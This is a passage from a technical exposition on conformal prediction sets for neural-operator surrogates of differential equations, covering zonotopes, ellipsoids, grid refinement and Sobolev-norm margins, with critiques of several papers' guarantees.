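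Changing the score is more flexible. The new score can be the larger of the maximum ratio inside the critical region and the 90% quantile of the ratios elsewhere. If the user fixes the region before calibration, this is one number per function and the rank argument applies unchanged. With probability at least 1 − α, the band then contains the truth at every grid point of the region and at 90% of the other points. This guarantee doesn't cover a hot spot that moves from one input to the next, unless the rule for finding it uses only the input and the frozen networks.

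## Keeping the dependence between points: zonotope sets for Burgers' equation

A band sets a lower and an upper limit at each point but does not restrict how the values at different points combine. If the limits at two neighbouring grid points both lie 2.5 units from the prediction, the band contains functions that are 2.5 above the prediction at one point and 2.5 below it at the next, even though a surrogate's errors at neighbouring points usually have the same sign. A set that accounts for this dependence can exclude such functions.

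Gray and colleagues, who first described their method in a preprint, *Guaranteed confidence-band enclosures for PDE surrogates* (2025), build sets of this kind. Their main example is Burgers' equation on a grid of 1,024 points. A Fourier neural operator takes the initial state and predicts the state 1.25 time units later. Every initial state has the form

u(x, 0) = sin(aπx) + cos(bπx) + 1/cosh(cπx),

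with a, b and c between −3 and 3, so three numbers determine the whole problem. The researchers draw these numbers by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws evenly over each parameter's range. Such draws are not independent, but they are exchangeable if their order is random, and the coverage proof needs nothing more.

### From 1,024 values to 32 coefficients

The surrogate's error on one held-out function is a list of 1,024 numbers, the true value minus the prediction at each grid point. Stacking the errors of n functions gives a table with n rows and 1,024 columns. The singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites this table as U S Vᵀ. Each column of V is an error shape, a curve over the whole domain, and the shapes come in order of how much they contribute to the errors. The diagonal matrix S holds the sizes of these contributions, and row i of U holds the coefficients of error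 i, so that

eᵢ(x) = Uᵢ₁ s₁ v₁(x) + Uᵢ₂ s₂ v₂(x) + …

Errors at neighbouring points are correlated, so a few shapes account for most of the variation. Gray and colleagues keep enough shapes to capture a high share of it, often 99%. For Burgers' equation they keep 32, so each error function becomes a point in 32 dimensions. The other 992 dimensions need separate treatment, as did the part of a curve dropped in the projection method of Lei and colleagues.

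### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a convex shape with flat sides, defined by a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₚ called generators. It consists of all points

c + ξ₁g₁ + … + ξₚgₚ, with every ξ between −1 and 1.

A zonotope with one generator is a line segment, and one with two is a parallelogram. In the plane, three generators in different directions give a hexagon.

A zonotope for the errors at two neighbouring grid points might have centre (0, 0) and generators (2, 2) and (0.5, −0.5). The first generator moves both errors the same way, and the second moves them apart by a smaller amount. The result is a rectangle tilted by 45 degrees. Neither error can exceed 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 in magnitude, which matches the ±2.5 band above. The pair (2, 1.5) lies inside the zonotope, with ξ₁ = 0.875 and ξ₂ = 0.5. The pair (2, −2) is within both limits but lies outside the zonotope because it would need ξ₂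 = 4. The zonotope has area 8, compared with 25 for the square with the same limits.

The simplest way to fit a zonotope to the errors is to draw a box from the lowest to the highest value of each coefficient. The box has one generator per direction and is rotated in the original coordinates. The convex hull of the points, the smallest convex shape that contains them all, can give a closer fit. A linear program finds a zonotope around the hull with the smallest total generator length, given a list of allowed directions. Finding the hull takes a lot of computation in many dimensions, so Gray and colleagues recommend the rotated box for larger problems.

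### A family that shrinks to a point

Calibration needs a range of sets to choose from. Gray and colleagues pick a central point p, the core, which should lie where the errors are densest. One of their choices is the observed error nearest the mean, measured by the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the spread and correlation of the coefficients. They then shrink the zonotope Z towards p. With a scale τ from 0 to 1, the family is

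Z_τ = p + τ(Z − p).

Z_τ is the whole zonotope at τ = 1 and the single point p at τ = 0. (Gray and colleagues use 1 − τ as their parameter.) Each Z_τ is also a zonotope, with generators τgᵢ and a centre that moves from c to p as τ falls. In the two-point example with p = (0.4, 0.4), the set at τ = 0.5 has centre (0.2, 0.2) and generators (1, 1) and (0.25, −0.25).

The sets are nested, meaning that each contains all the smaller ones. This holds because shrinking Z towards p moves each point along the segment joining it to p, and that segment lies inside Z, which is convex and contains p. The published proof uses the flat sides of the zonotope and inverts the matrix of generators, which is impossible when there are more generators than dimensions. The segment argument covers that case and any other convex shape.

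To calibrate, the user finds, for each calibration error, the smallest τ at which the set contains it. For the pair (2, 1.5), this τ is 0.84. The threshold q̂ is the usual k-th smallest of these n values, and the prediction set uses Z_q̂. Gray and colleagues find each τ by testing a fine grid of levels and rounding towards the larger set, which is conservative. On a laptop, calibration for Burgers' equation took 75 seconds, most of it spent on this search, and each later prediction took 0.02 seconds.

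For a box, τ can be computed without the search. Each direction has a ratio, which is the distance from the core to the error divided by the distance from the core to the face of the box on that side. The required τ is the largest of these ratios. For a general zonotope, a small linear program gives τ exactly.

### Nested sets and scores are the same thing

Gray and colleagues describe their approach as building the sets directly instead of starting from a nonconformity score. Gupta, Kuchibhotla and Ramdas (2019) proved in *Nested conformal prediction and quantile out-of-bag ensemble methods* that the two approaches are equivalent. Given a nested family of sets indexed by t, the score of a candidate y is the smallest t whose set contains y. Conversely, a score s gives the nested sets {y : s(x, y) ≤ t}, and applying the first definition to these sets recovers s. For example, intervals of half-width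 t around a prediction correspond to the absolute error.

The number τ is therefore a nonconformity score, as Gray and colleagues acknowledge, so the rank argument applies to it. For a rotated box centred on the core, τ is the supremum score of the modulated band, computed from 32 coefficients instead of 1,024 grid values.

Because of the equivalence, the conditions of split conformal prediction also apply here. Gupta and colleagues use one part of the data to determine the family of sets and another to calibrate it, and they require the largest set to be the whole output space so that every possible output has a score. The preprint's procedure meets neither condition, because it fits the zonotope to the calibration errors themselves and the largest set in its family is Z.

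### Back to the grid

Turning coefficients back into curves is a linear operation, and the image of a zonotope under a linear map is the zonotope with the mapped centre and generators. The step involves no approximation. Each of the 32 generators becomes a curve hⱼ(x) over the domain, and the prediction set consists of the functions

û(x) + c(x) + ξ₁h₁(x) + … + ξ₃₂h₃₂(x),

where û is the surrogate's prediction. The same 32 numbers ξ apply at every x, which is how the set keeps the dependence between points. Its shape and size do not depend on the input, so unlike a band with a learned error estimate it cannot widen for hard inputs.

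The limits at a single point x are û(x) + c(x) ± (|h₁(x)| + … + |h₃₂(x)|). Plotting them gives an ordinary band, which contains more functions than the set does. The set can therefore give tighter bounds on quantities that combine several points, such as the steepness of a front, which depends on the difference between neighbouring values. In the two-point example, the errors differ by at most 1 inside the zonotope and by up to 5 inside the band. Whenever the true function lies in the set, all such bounds hold at once, so the user can compute as many as needed without a correction. The set does not improve the upper bound on the function's maximum, which depends only on the upper limits.

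### Measuring the size of a set in 1,024 dimensions

Volume is a poor measure of size in so many dimensions. A set that is 10% narrower in every direction has a volume about 10⁴⁷ times smaller. For surrogates of differential equations, Gray and colleagues instead average the areas of the set's two-dimensional projections onto pairs of grid points. A band projects to a rectangle, while a zonotope can project to a thin slanted strip, so a set that keeps the dependence between points can have a smaller average area. In the two-point example, the area is 8 for the zonotope and 25 for the band, although both have the same limits at each point.

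The table gives the results at α = 0.1. The "band" is the modulated supremum band, scaled by the standard deviation of the errors.

| Problem and surrogate | Coverage, band | Coverage, rotated box | Coverage, zonotope | Area, band | Area, rotated box | Area, zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, FNO | 89.4% | 91.4% | 88.6% | 3.96 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Burgers, DeepONet | 90.9% | 92.8% | 89.7% | 2,513 | 5.87 | 8.33 |
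| Wave equation, FNO | 86.0% | 89.2% | 90.0% | 35,880 | 0.0057 | 0.0053 |
| Navier–Stokes, FNO | 86.8% | 89.2% | 87.3% | 92,510 | 34.2 | 35.3 |

For Burgers' equation with the FNO, the zonotope's average area is about a twentieth of the band's. Some of that gain comes from thinner projections and some may come from narrower limits, and the areas alone cannot separate the two. The general zonotope is not always better than the rotated box. It is a third smaller for the FNO on Burgers' equation, about the same size on Navier–Stokes, and 42% larger for the DeepONet. (The paper's main text and appendix disagree on the DeepONet results, and the table follows the appendix.)

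The areas in the last three rows suggest that the band failed as a baseline. A square with an area of 35,880 has sides of about 190, yet the initial waves in that problem are at most 1 high. The likely cause is a standard deviation close to zero at some grid points, which Wang and colleagues avoided with smoothing and a floor. A floor would probably make the band much narrower, so these rows are little evidence of how much the zonotope improves on a well-tuned band.

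### Which functions the coverage figures come from

The descriptions of the Burgers data conflict. The main text of the published paper gives 1,025 functions for training, 500 for calibration and 503 for testing. The appendix gives 2,048, 1,000 and 1,048, and a table there lists 2,048 functions as calibration data.

The percentages fit none of these test sets. All the Burgers coverages are multiples of 1/1,024. For example, the zonotope's 88.57% is 907 out of 1,024, and no count out of 503 or 1,048 rounds to it. The researchers most likely split 2,048 held-out functions equally between calibration and testing. One of their smaller data sets fits the same pattern, since it lists 628 cases and its coverages are multiples of 1/314. The Navier–Stokes figures fit 600 test functions.

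With 1,024 functions each for calibration and testing, measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, so the 88.6%, 89.4% and 91.4% in the first row are within ordinary variation around 90%. These results rule out a large loss of coverage on this problem, but not a loss of one or two points.

### Ellipsoids and copulas

Gray and colleagues also compare two earlier ways of handling dependent outputs. Messoudi, Destercke and Rousseau (2022), in *Ellipsoidal conformal inference for Multi-Target Regression*, use ellipsoids. The basic form of the score is

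s = √(eᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ e),

where e is the vector of errors and Σ̂ is an estimate of its covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of errors varies together. The set s ≤ q̂ is an ellipsoid, stretched along the directions in which the errors usually vary.

The same researchers had earlier used copulas, in *Copula-based conformal prediction for Multi-Target Regression* (Messoudi, Destercke and Rousseau, 2021). A copula is a function that turns the separate probabilities of several events into the probability that they all happen. The method estimates a copula from the calibration scores and uses it to find how wide each output's interval must be for all of them to contain the true values together 90% of the time. Dependence affects only these widths, so the prediction set is still a box with sides parallel to the axes and does not exclude pairs such as (2, −2) in the example.

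The next table compares the methods on five data sets with 2 to 18 outputs, again at α = 0.1. Gray and colleagues report volumes. The table converts each volume to the side length of a cube (or square) with the same volume, so that data sets with different numbers of outputs are easier to compare.

| Data set | Outputs | Band | Copula | Ellipsoid | Rotated box | Zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
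| Bias | 2 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Music | 2 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Indoor | 2 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| SGMM | 4 | 0.071 | 0.074 | 0.006 | 0.039 | 0.040 |
| Crime | 18 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The simple band is the smallest set or close to it with two outputs, but with 4 and 18 outputs the ellipsoid is the smallest by a wide margin. On the Crime data, its equivalent side is about half that of the rotated box and a fifth that of the band. In many dimensions, most of a box's volume lies in its corners. An ellipsoid leaves the corners out, and this excludes few errors because an error must be extreme in every direction at once to fall in a corner.

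The ellipsoid and copula columns have no entries for the differential equations. A covariance matrix for 1,024 grid points has 524,800 separate entries, and 500 errors are too few to determine them, so the estimated matrix has no inverse. *Conformal Prediction for Hierarchical Data* (2024), which treats related ellipsoids, uses a pseudo-inverse, which ignores the directions in which the estimation errors do not vary. On a fine grid this would make the set unbounded, because a candidate could move any distance along an ignored direction without raising its score.

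If the errors at 1,024 points were independent, a copula method would need about 9,700 calibration functions, almost as many as the Bonferroni correction. Real errors are dependent, so it needs fewer. However, the simple one-parameter copulas that Messoudi and colleagues consider treat every pair of outputs as equally dependent, whereas on a grid the errors at neighbouring points are almost identical and those at distant points are nearly unrelated. Gray and colleagues suggest that functional outputs would need more advanced copulas built from pairs of outputs.

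After the reduction to 32 coefficients, a few hundred errors are enough to estimate a covariance matrix, so the difficulty with ellipsoids disappears. Given the results on the Crime data, an ellipsoid in those 32 dimensions could well be smaller than the zonotope. Gray and colleagues chose zonotopes partly because they are closed under Cartesian products. The product of a zonotope and a box is another zonotope, whereas an ellipsoid does not remain an ellipsoid when combined with a box. They use this property for the discarded directions.

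### The 992 discarded directions

The calibrated set in 32 dimensions bounds only the part of the error that the 32 retained shapes can represent. To cover the rest, Gray and colleagues take the lowest and highest calibration values in each discarded direction and attach the resulting box to the zonotope. The size of the box does not depend on α. They argue that the guarantee is unchanged because the number of data points is the same and the box contains all of them.

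The box contains all n calibration errors, but the guarantee concerns a new error that was not used to construct it. In a direction chosen in advance, the new coefficient falls outside the calibration range when it is the smallest or largest of the n + 1 values. Under exchangeability, this has probability 2/(n + 1), or 0.4% for n = 500. Summing over the 992 directions bounds the probability of leaving the box by 992 × 2/501 = 3.96, which is uninformative because it exceeds 1. With 1,024 calibration functions, the bound is still 1.94.

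The true probability depends on how exits in different directions are related. If the coefficients in different directions were independent, a new error would stay inside the box with probability 1.9% for n = 500 and 14% for n = 1,024. If the same few functions were extreme in every direction, a new error would fall outside the box with probability close to 0.4% for n = 500.

The calculation also makes the method look better than it is when the calibration errors determine the directions, as they do in the preprint. The last SVD directions are those along which the calibration errors vary least, so new errors tend to vary more along them than the calibration errors did. On a grid of 1,024 points, 500 errors span at most 500 dimensions. In the remaining directions, at least 524 of them, every calibration coefficient is exactly zero and the box has no thickness. A new error can therefore fall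 inside the set only if it is a linear combination of the 500 calibration errors. With two calibration errors on a grid of three points, for example, the set lies in a plane, and a new error almost never falls exactly on that plane.

The measured coverage of about 90% shows that nothing so drastic happened in the Burgers experiment. Only three parameters vary between functions, so an unusual input probably produces extreme coefficients in many directions at once, and the same errors leave the set in several of them. A new error may also leave the set along its thin directions by so little that a test with a numerical tolerance counts it as inside. Either way, the coverage is an empirical result for this family of inputs and would not carry over to a problem such as Darcy flow with random permeability maps, where the errors can vary in many more ways.

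A general result points the same way. Lützow, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction*, study methods that fit several parameters of a prediction set and calibrate it on the same data. Under mild conditions, the expected miss rate is at most

(number of fitted parameters) × (r + 1)/(n + 1),

where r is the number of rounds in which the procedure drops the data points that constrain the set and refits it. A box in 992 directions has 1,984 faces, each a fitted parameter. With no removals, the bound is 1,984/501, the same 3.96 as before. Guaranteeing 90% coverage this way would take 19,839 calibration functions.

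### Fitting the shape on separate functions

Reusing the calibration errors also causes a problem, though a smaller one, in the 32 retained directions. If the 32 coefficients were independent and n were 500, the box drawn around the calibration errors, which is the largest set in the family, would contain a new error with probability (1 − 2/501)³², or 88%. The calibrated set for α = 0.1 is smaller because it leaves out 49 of the 500 calibration errors, so its true coverage would be below 88% instead of the claimed 90%.

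The repair is to choose the error shapes from the SVD, the number of them to keep, the core and the zonotope before calibration, since all of these shape the set. One group of held-out functions can be used for these choices, and a second group then supplies the scores. The surrogate's own training functions are a poor choice for the first group, as they are for UQNO's error estimator.

Once the fitting and calibration functions are separate, some calibration errors will fall outside the zonotope. No set in the original family contains these errors, so they have no score. The family should continue beyond τ = 1, with Z_τ growing away from the core without limit, which meets the condition that the largest set be the whole space. Scoring the outside errors as if they lay on the boundary would understate how far out they are and could make the resulting set too small. With the extended family,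 the pair (2, −2) in the two-point example has a score of 4. If more than a tenth of the calibration errors lie outside the fitted zonotope, q̂ is above 1.

The discarded directions need a place in the score too. One way is to treat them together. Let R be the largest absolute value, over the grid, of whatever remains of an error after subtracting its 32 retained shapes, and let R₀ be a typical value of R among the fitting functions. The score

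max(τ, R/R₀)

is one number per function, so the rank argument gives the whole grid function coverage of at least 1 − α. The prediction set becomes the calibrated zonotope with an extra margin of q̂R₀ at every grid point, which is still a zonotope. If R₀ is too small, as it may be when the same functions determine the shapes, q̂ rises and the zonotope becomes wider than necessary, but coverage holds. No direction has zero thickness, and the method works with far fewer functions than grid points.

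The drawback is that fewer functions are left for calibration. Two later methods avoid splitting the data by relying on bounds like the one above. The 2026 paper by Lützow and colleagues fits several parameters of the set together. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Eichelbeck and colleagues, 2025) places uncertain quantities inside the model, at the outputs and optionally among the network's parameters. A linear program finds the smallest ranges for these quantities that explain all the data. The resulting zonotope changes with the input, unlike the set of Gray and colleagues.

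These methods suit outputs with few dimensions. A box in 32 directions fixed in advance has 64 faces, and the bound guarantees 90% coverage with 639 calibration functions. The recommended form of zono-conformal prediction fits at least one range per output, so on the 1,024-point Burgers grid it would need more than 10,000 calibration functions for the same guarantee. Nine are enough when the shape is already fixed and only a single threshold is calibrated.

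## From grid values to the continuous function: Poisson's equation and finer grids

The guarantees so far apply only at the calibration grid points, but an engineer usually needs the field between them too. Stent and Boullé tested whether a band calibrated on a coarse grid still works on a finer one.

Their Darcy solutions have 420 points along each axis. They had calibrated network pairs on the six coarser grids, with 12 to 84 points per axis, and they moved each band to the full grid in two ways.

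- They ran both networks directly on the fine-grid input, which researchers call zero-shot super-resolution. Coverage was zero for all six training grids.
- They kept the coarse-grid band and filled in the gaps by spectral interpolation, which fits a sum of waves to the known values and evaluates the sum at the new points. Coverage was close to zero for training grids of up to 42 points per axis and reached the 90% target at 84.

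UQNO's Hoeffding correction is meant for the step from grid values to the continuous function, but it did not help here. Its wider bands also reached the target only at 84 points per axis, and only with interpolation. The 84 × 84 grid contains 4% of the fine grid's points, so a calibration grid can be much coarser than the fine grid. But a user with only coarse-grid data could not have known that 84 points per axis were enough and 42 were not.

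Coverage can fall to zero without a large increase in error. *SirenFNO* (2026), a paper on a variant of the Fourier neural operator (FNO), reports that a standard FNO trained on a 32 × 32 Darcy grid has an average relative error of 7.3% on that grid and 8.0% on a 64 × 64 grid. Suppose a surrogate's errors within every function are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the band extends 1.7 either side of the prediction. The band then contains 91% of each function's points, so every function meets a 90% requirement. If the standard deviation rises by 10%, about the increase in *SirenFNO*, the band contains 88% of the points, and every function fails.

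Other tests showed a larger loss of accuracy. In *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators* (2025), FNOs trained at one resolution on Darcy, Burgers and Navier–Stokes data did not predict consistently well at finer or coarser resolutions. The Navier–Stokes predictions also developed spurious fine-scale patterns that grew from one time step to the next.

### What a coarse grid cannot determine

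At 12 equally spaced points on the unit interval, the waves sin(2πx) and sin(26πx) have identical values. The second completes 13 cycles across the interval instead of one, which adds exactly one full cycle between neighboring grid points. Because of this effect, called aliasing, no amount of data on the 12-point grid can show which of the two waves is the true solution.

Aliasing also explains why an FNO's output on a fine grid differs from its coarse-grid output with the gaps filled in. Each layer applies a nonlinear function at every grid point, which creates high frequencies, and a coarse grid turns these into low ones. The network learns weights that suit this distortion on the training grid, but the distortion changes with the grid.

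Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, prove that the problem does not depend on the network design. They construct a family of simple linear operators that agree at every training point but can differ at the points in between. One training example is enough to learn the operator perfectly on the training grid. But for any learning method there is an operator in the family whose expected squared error on a grid m times finer is at least

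(b²/4)(1 − 1/m),

where b is the smallest size that the input functions can have at any point. The factor 1 − 1/m is the share of test points that are new. More training functions don't lower the bound, because none of them contains a value at the new points.

The theorem assumes that the learner knows each input function everywhere, not just on a grid. This assumption separates discretisation invariance from accuracy at locations where the training data had no outputs, two properties that are often confused. A model is discretisation-invariant if its output converges as the input grid becomes finer, but that doesn't determine whether the output is right at those locations.

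Finer predictions are possible if the outputs cannot vary too quickly. Subedi and Tewari's sufficient condition is Hölder continuity, which means that the values at two points a distance r apart differ by at most c·rᵝ for fixed c and β. They then bound the error on the fine grid by the error on the coarse grid plus a term for the gaps between coarse grid points. Solutions of many elliptic and parabolic equations, such as steady and time-dependent heat conduction, are Hölder continuous. Any conformal guarantee for the continuous function needs such an assumption, because the rank argument applies only to scores the user can compute.

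### A score that approximates an integral

Millard, Lindemann and Baheri (2025), in *Split Conformal Prediction in the Function Space with Neural Operators*, want a prediction set of continuous functions. They measure the size of an error function h by its L² norm, the square root of the integral of h² over the domain. On a grid they approximate the integral by

‖h‖_w² = w₁h(x₁)² + … + w_M h(x_M)²,

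where wⱼ is the area of the grid cell at point xⱼ. As the cells shrink, this sum converges to the integral.

The weights matter on uneven grids. Suppose the error is 1 on the first tenth of the unit interval and 0 elsewhere, so its L² norm is 0.32. On a uniform grid, the plain root mean square over the points is also 0.32. On a grid with half of its points in that first tenth, the plain root mean square is 0.71, while the weighted one is still 0.32.

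Millard and colleagues tested this on the two-dimensional Poisson equation with three kinds of grid, using 1,000 functions for calibration. In practice, they compute the score by dividing the weighted norm of the error by the weighted norm of the prediction. The table gives the calibrated threshold at α = 0.1.

| Grid | Threshold, plain norm | Threshold, weighted norm |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.0281 | 0.0281 |
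| Points concentrated in the centre | 0.0287 | 0.0282 |
| Points concentrated near the boundary | 0.0328 | 0.0308 |

The weights reduce the relative spread of the thresholds from 8.6% to 5.1%. The threshold for the boundary grid is still 10% higher than for the uniform grid, presumably because the network's own errors change with the grid, which weighting cannot correct.

### The bilipschitz assumption

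Split conformal prediction with the weighted norm guarantees only that the *sum* is at most q̂ with probability at least 1 − α. To reach the integral, Millard and colleagues assume that sampling a function on the grid roughly preserves distances. For all functions u and v in the output space, there must be constants c₁ and c₂ with

c₁‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖u − v‖_w ≤ c₂‖u − v‖, where 0 < c₁ ≤ 1 ≤ c₂.

A map with this property is called bilipschitz. If u is the truth and v is the prediction, the left-hand inequality implies that the true L² error is at most q̂/c₁ whenever the weighted error is at most q̂. The set of all functions within q̂/c₁ of the prediction therefore contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α. With c₁ = 0.8, for example, the radius is 25% larger than the calibrated threshold q̂.

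No grid satisfies the assumption for all functions. On a grid with spacing h, adding the wave A sin(πx/h) to any function leaves its grid values unchanged, because the wave is zero at every grid point. The weighted distance between the old and new functions is therefore zero, while their L² distance is about 0.7A. The inequality can then hold only if c₁ is zero, which makes the radius q̂/c₁ infinite.

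Millard and colleagues justify the assumption by supposing that the solutions are smooth enough to have well-defined values at single points, but the sine wave that violates it has derivatives of every order. Limiting the size of the functions and their derivatives doesn't help either, because the ratio of the two distances is zero however small the sine wave's amplitude A is. Millard and colleagues also suggest that keeping enough terms of a series expansion would satisfy the inequality, but two functions that differ only in the dropped terms violate it in the same way.

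The inequality does hold for some restricted classes of functions. On a uniform periodic grid, the weighted norm equals the L² norm for any sum of waves with frequencies below half the number of grid points, so c₁ = c₂ = 1. The inequality may also hold for families of solutions with few free parameters, such as the three-parameter Burgers problem, if the grid is fine enough that different solutions have different grid values.

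In an appendix, Millard and colleagues narrow the assumption to solutions of a given differential equation. They argue that solutions are regular if they change at most in proportion to the input. That condition is too weak, because the operator that returns its input unchanged satisfies it and produces every possible input as an output. A second gap is harder to close, because the score compares the truth with a network's prediction, which usually isn't an exact solution. The researchers expect predictions to lie in or near the class of solutions, but a prediction can be near that class and still differ from the truth by a wave that the grid misses.

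In the experiments, they set c₁ = 1 because their grids are fine. The reported radius is therefore the ordinary threshold for the grid, and extending it to continuous functions assumes that no information is lost by using the grid.

An L² ball doesn't directly give a band, because it allows tall, narrow spikes. To draw a band, Millard and colleagues sample many predictions from a randomised network, keep those inside the ball, and take the lowest and highest value at each point. For one-dimensional Darcy flow with dropout, 90.0% of the true functions lay in the ball and 92.0% of the points lay in the band. With a different randomised network, the figures were 90.0% and 88.1%. The guarantee applies to the ball, while the share of points in the band depends on how well the sampled predictions spread.

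### Extrapolating the threshold

Millard and colleagues also propose a way to adjust the threshold for a finer grid. They model it as the sum of three errors:

- **Discretisation error**, which shrinks as the grid becomes finer.
- **Calibration error**, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n calibration functions.
- **Misspecification error**, the network's own prediction error at that resolution.

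This is a rough guide rather than a theorem, partly because the finite calibration set can lower the threshold as well as raise it. The third term has no useful theoretical bound, so they measured thresholds at several resolutions above the training resolution and found that the logarithm of the threshold rose roughly linearly with resolution. They fit q̂(R) = exp(kR + b), where R is the resolution and k and b are the fitted slope and intercept, and used it to estimate the threshold for the target grid.

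| Problem | Threshold from the coarser grid | Coverage on the fine grid | Extrapolated threshold | Coverage on the fine grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darcy, one dimension | 0.00771 | 87.8% | 0.00811 | 90.9% |
| Poisson, two dimensions | 0.0966 | 19.9% | 0.1077 | 74.9% |

For Darcy flow the original shortfall was small, and the extrapolation removed it. For Poisson's equation the extrapolation recovered most of the lost coverage but left a gap of 15 percentage points, far more than chance would produce with 1,000 test functions. The Poisson threshold rose by only 11%, yet 55% of the test functions have errors between the old threshold and the new one. When errors vary this little from function to function, most of them exceed a threshold that is slightly too small, as in Stent and Boullé's Darcy test.

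Coverage can be worse on a coarser grid than on a finer one. A Darcy threshold calibrated on 1,040 points had 85% coverage on 1,536 points but only 65% on 512.

The exponential formula cannot hold at every resolution. If k is positive, the threshold grows without limit as the grid becomes finer, whereas the error of a continuous prediction levels off. The fit is therefore usable only over a limited range of resolutions, which the user has to choose. Millard and colleagues acknowledge that the slope depends on a careful choice of calibration resolutions and that the extrapolated threshold has no coverage guarantee. Recalibrating on the fine grid restores the guarantee but requires a few hundred solver runs at that resolution.

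### Sobolev norms and the unseen frequencies

An additive allowance for what the grid misses works where the multiplicative constant c₁ fails. Patel and Tewari derive one in *Distribution-Free Robust Predict-Then-Optimize in Function Spaces*. They write each output on a periodic domain as a sum of waves, with a coefficient uₙ for each frequency n. (In two dimensions, n is a pair of whole numbers.) They measure its size with the Sobolev norm

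‖u‖ₛ² = Σₙ (1 + |n|²)ˢ uₙ².

For s = 0 this is the ordinary L² norm. For larger s, high frequencies get more weight, so the norm is finite only if their coefficients shrink fast enough. A wave of frequency 10 with coefficient 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the squared norm at s = 0 and about 1 at s = 2. Roughly, s = 1 also measures the function's slopes and s = 2 its curvature.

The surrogate predicts the coefficients of all frequencies up to N in each direction and sets the rest to zero. The calibration data contain the same frequencies. Let u_N be the true function with all higher frequencies removed, and let r = s − τ, where τ is a whole number between 1 and s. The score is

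S(a, u) = ‖Ĝ(a) − u_N‖ᵣ²,

and q̂ is the usual k-th smallest calibration score. For a new function, S is at most q̂ with probability at least 1 − α. The full squared error ‖Ĝ(a) − u‖ᵣ² is S plus the contribution of the frequencies above N, where the prediction is zero. The margin for that contribution follows in three steps.

1. The unseen contribution is the sum of (1 + |n|²)ʳ uₙ² over the frequencies above N.
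2. Since r = s − τ, each term equals (1 + |n|²)ˢ uₙ² divided by (1 + |n|²)^τ, and this divisor is larger than N^(2τ).
3. The unseen contribution is therefore at most ‖u‖ₛ²/N^(2τ). If the user knows a number B(a) that ‖u‖ₛ² cannot exceed for input a, the contribution is at most B(a)N^(−2τ).

Adding the two parts gives

P(‖Ĝ(a) − u‖ᵣ² ≤ q̂ + B(a)N^(−2τ)) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee covers the whole function and requires no assumption about how the sampling map preserves distances. The high-frequency wave that violated the bilipschitz assumption is no longer a problem because B(a) limits its size. If τ were zero, the margin would stay at B(a) for every N.

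A larger τ makes the margin shrink faster but measures the error in a weaker norm. The experiments use s = τ = 2, so r = 0 and the set is again an L² ball. In two dimensions, a Sobolev norm bounds a function's value at every point only if r is greater than 1. If r, s and τ are whole numbers, this requires r of at least 2 and s of at least 3. The solutions must then be smoother, and the user must know a bound on a stronger norm.

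### Where the bound B comes from

The theory of elliptic equations gives a way to compute B from the input. The solution is smoother than the source term by two derivatives, and there is a constant C with ‖u‖ₛ² ≤ C‖f‖ₛ₋₂². We can find C for Poisson's equation on a periodic square with sides of length 2π. Differentiating a wave of frequency n twice multiplies it by a factor of size |n|², so each coefficient of the solution has size |fₙ|/|n|². At s = 2, the squared norm of u multiplies each squared coefficient by (1 + |n|²)², which is the same as multiplying |fₙ|² by (1 + 1/|n|²)². This factor is largest at |n| = 1, so C = 4.

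The next table gives B for the equations that Patel and Tewari tested. The last column gives the square root of the margin at N = 16, which is the largest possible L² size of the unseen part. Doubling N divides this bound by four.

| Equation | Input | B at s = 2 | Largest unseen part, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | source f | 4‖f‖₀² | 0.0078 ‖f‖₀ |
| Heat | initial temperature u₀ | ‖u₀‖₂² | 0.0039 ‖u₀‖₂ |
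| Quantum particle in a step-index fibre | initial state ψ | 18‖ψ‖₂² | 0.017 ‖ψ‖₂ |

For other equations, the theory often proves that a constant exists without giving its value, so the set's radius is unknown and the set is of no practical use. The elliptic result also assumes one fixed equation with a varying source, but in the Darcy problem the permeability map is the input, so the equation changes from case to case. If the permeability jumps where two kinds of rock meet, the slope of the pressure jumps too, and ‖u‖₂ is infinite.

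The Poisson margin is larger than it needs to be. The factor is 4 at frequency 1 but below 1.01 at frequencies above 16. The user also knows the source exactly and could add up only its high-frequency part. The user could even get the exact solution without a surrogate by dividing every coefficient of the source by |n|². The periodic heat equation can also be solved exactly without a surrogate, so both examples serve to check the calibration, which nobody would need for them in practice.

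### Coverage over the full spectrum

Patel and Tewari generated fields on a 64 × 64 grid and then removed the high frequencies from the training and calibration outputs. They trained separate networks on frequencies up to 16, 24 and 32, where 32 is the highest frequency a 64-point grid can represent. Each problem had 300 functions for training, 150 for calibration and 150 for testing. They counted a test function as covered only if its error over all frequencies was within the limit.

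For the quantum states, the thresholds without the margin consistently gave less than the target coverage. The shortfall was smaller when the network's outputs included more frequencies or the fields were smoother. With the margin, coverage reached the target in every setting, including those for the Poisson and heat equations. It was often well above the target when the networks kept few frequencies and the fields were rough. This is expected because the margin allows for the worst case, in which all of B(a) sits just above the cutoff.

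With 150 functions each for calibration and testing, measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points at α = 0.1, so the tests could not reveal a small error in the method. The theorem is stronger evidence if its assumptions hold.

One of these assumptions, which is easy to overlook, is that the calibration data contain the *exact* low-frequency coefficients of each solution. In the experiments they do, because the researchers solved each problem on the full grid and removed the high frequencies afterwards. Coefficients computed from values on a coarse grid are not exact, because aliasing adds the high frequencies to the low ones. If they are used for calibration, the margin applies to the wrong quantity. A user therefore needs solver runs on a finer grid than the network's, or a separate bound on the aliasing.

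### Scores that dominate the continuous one

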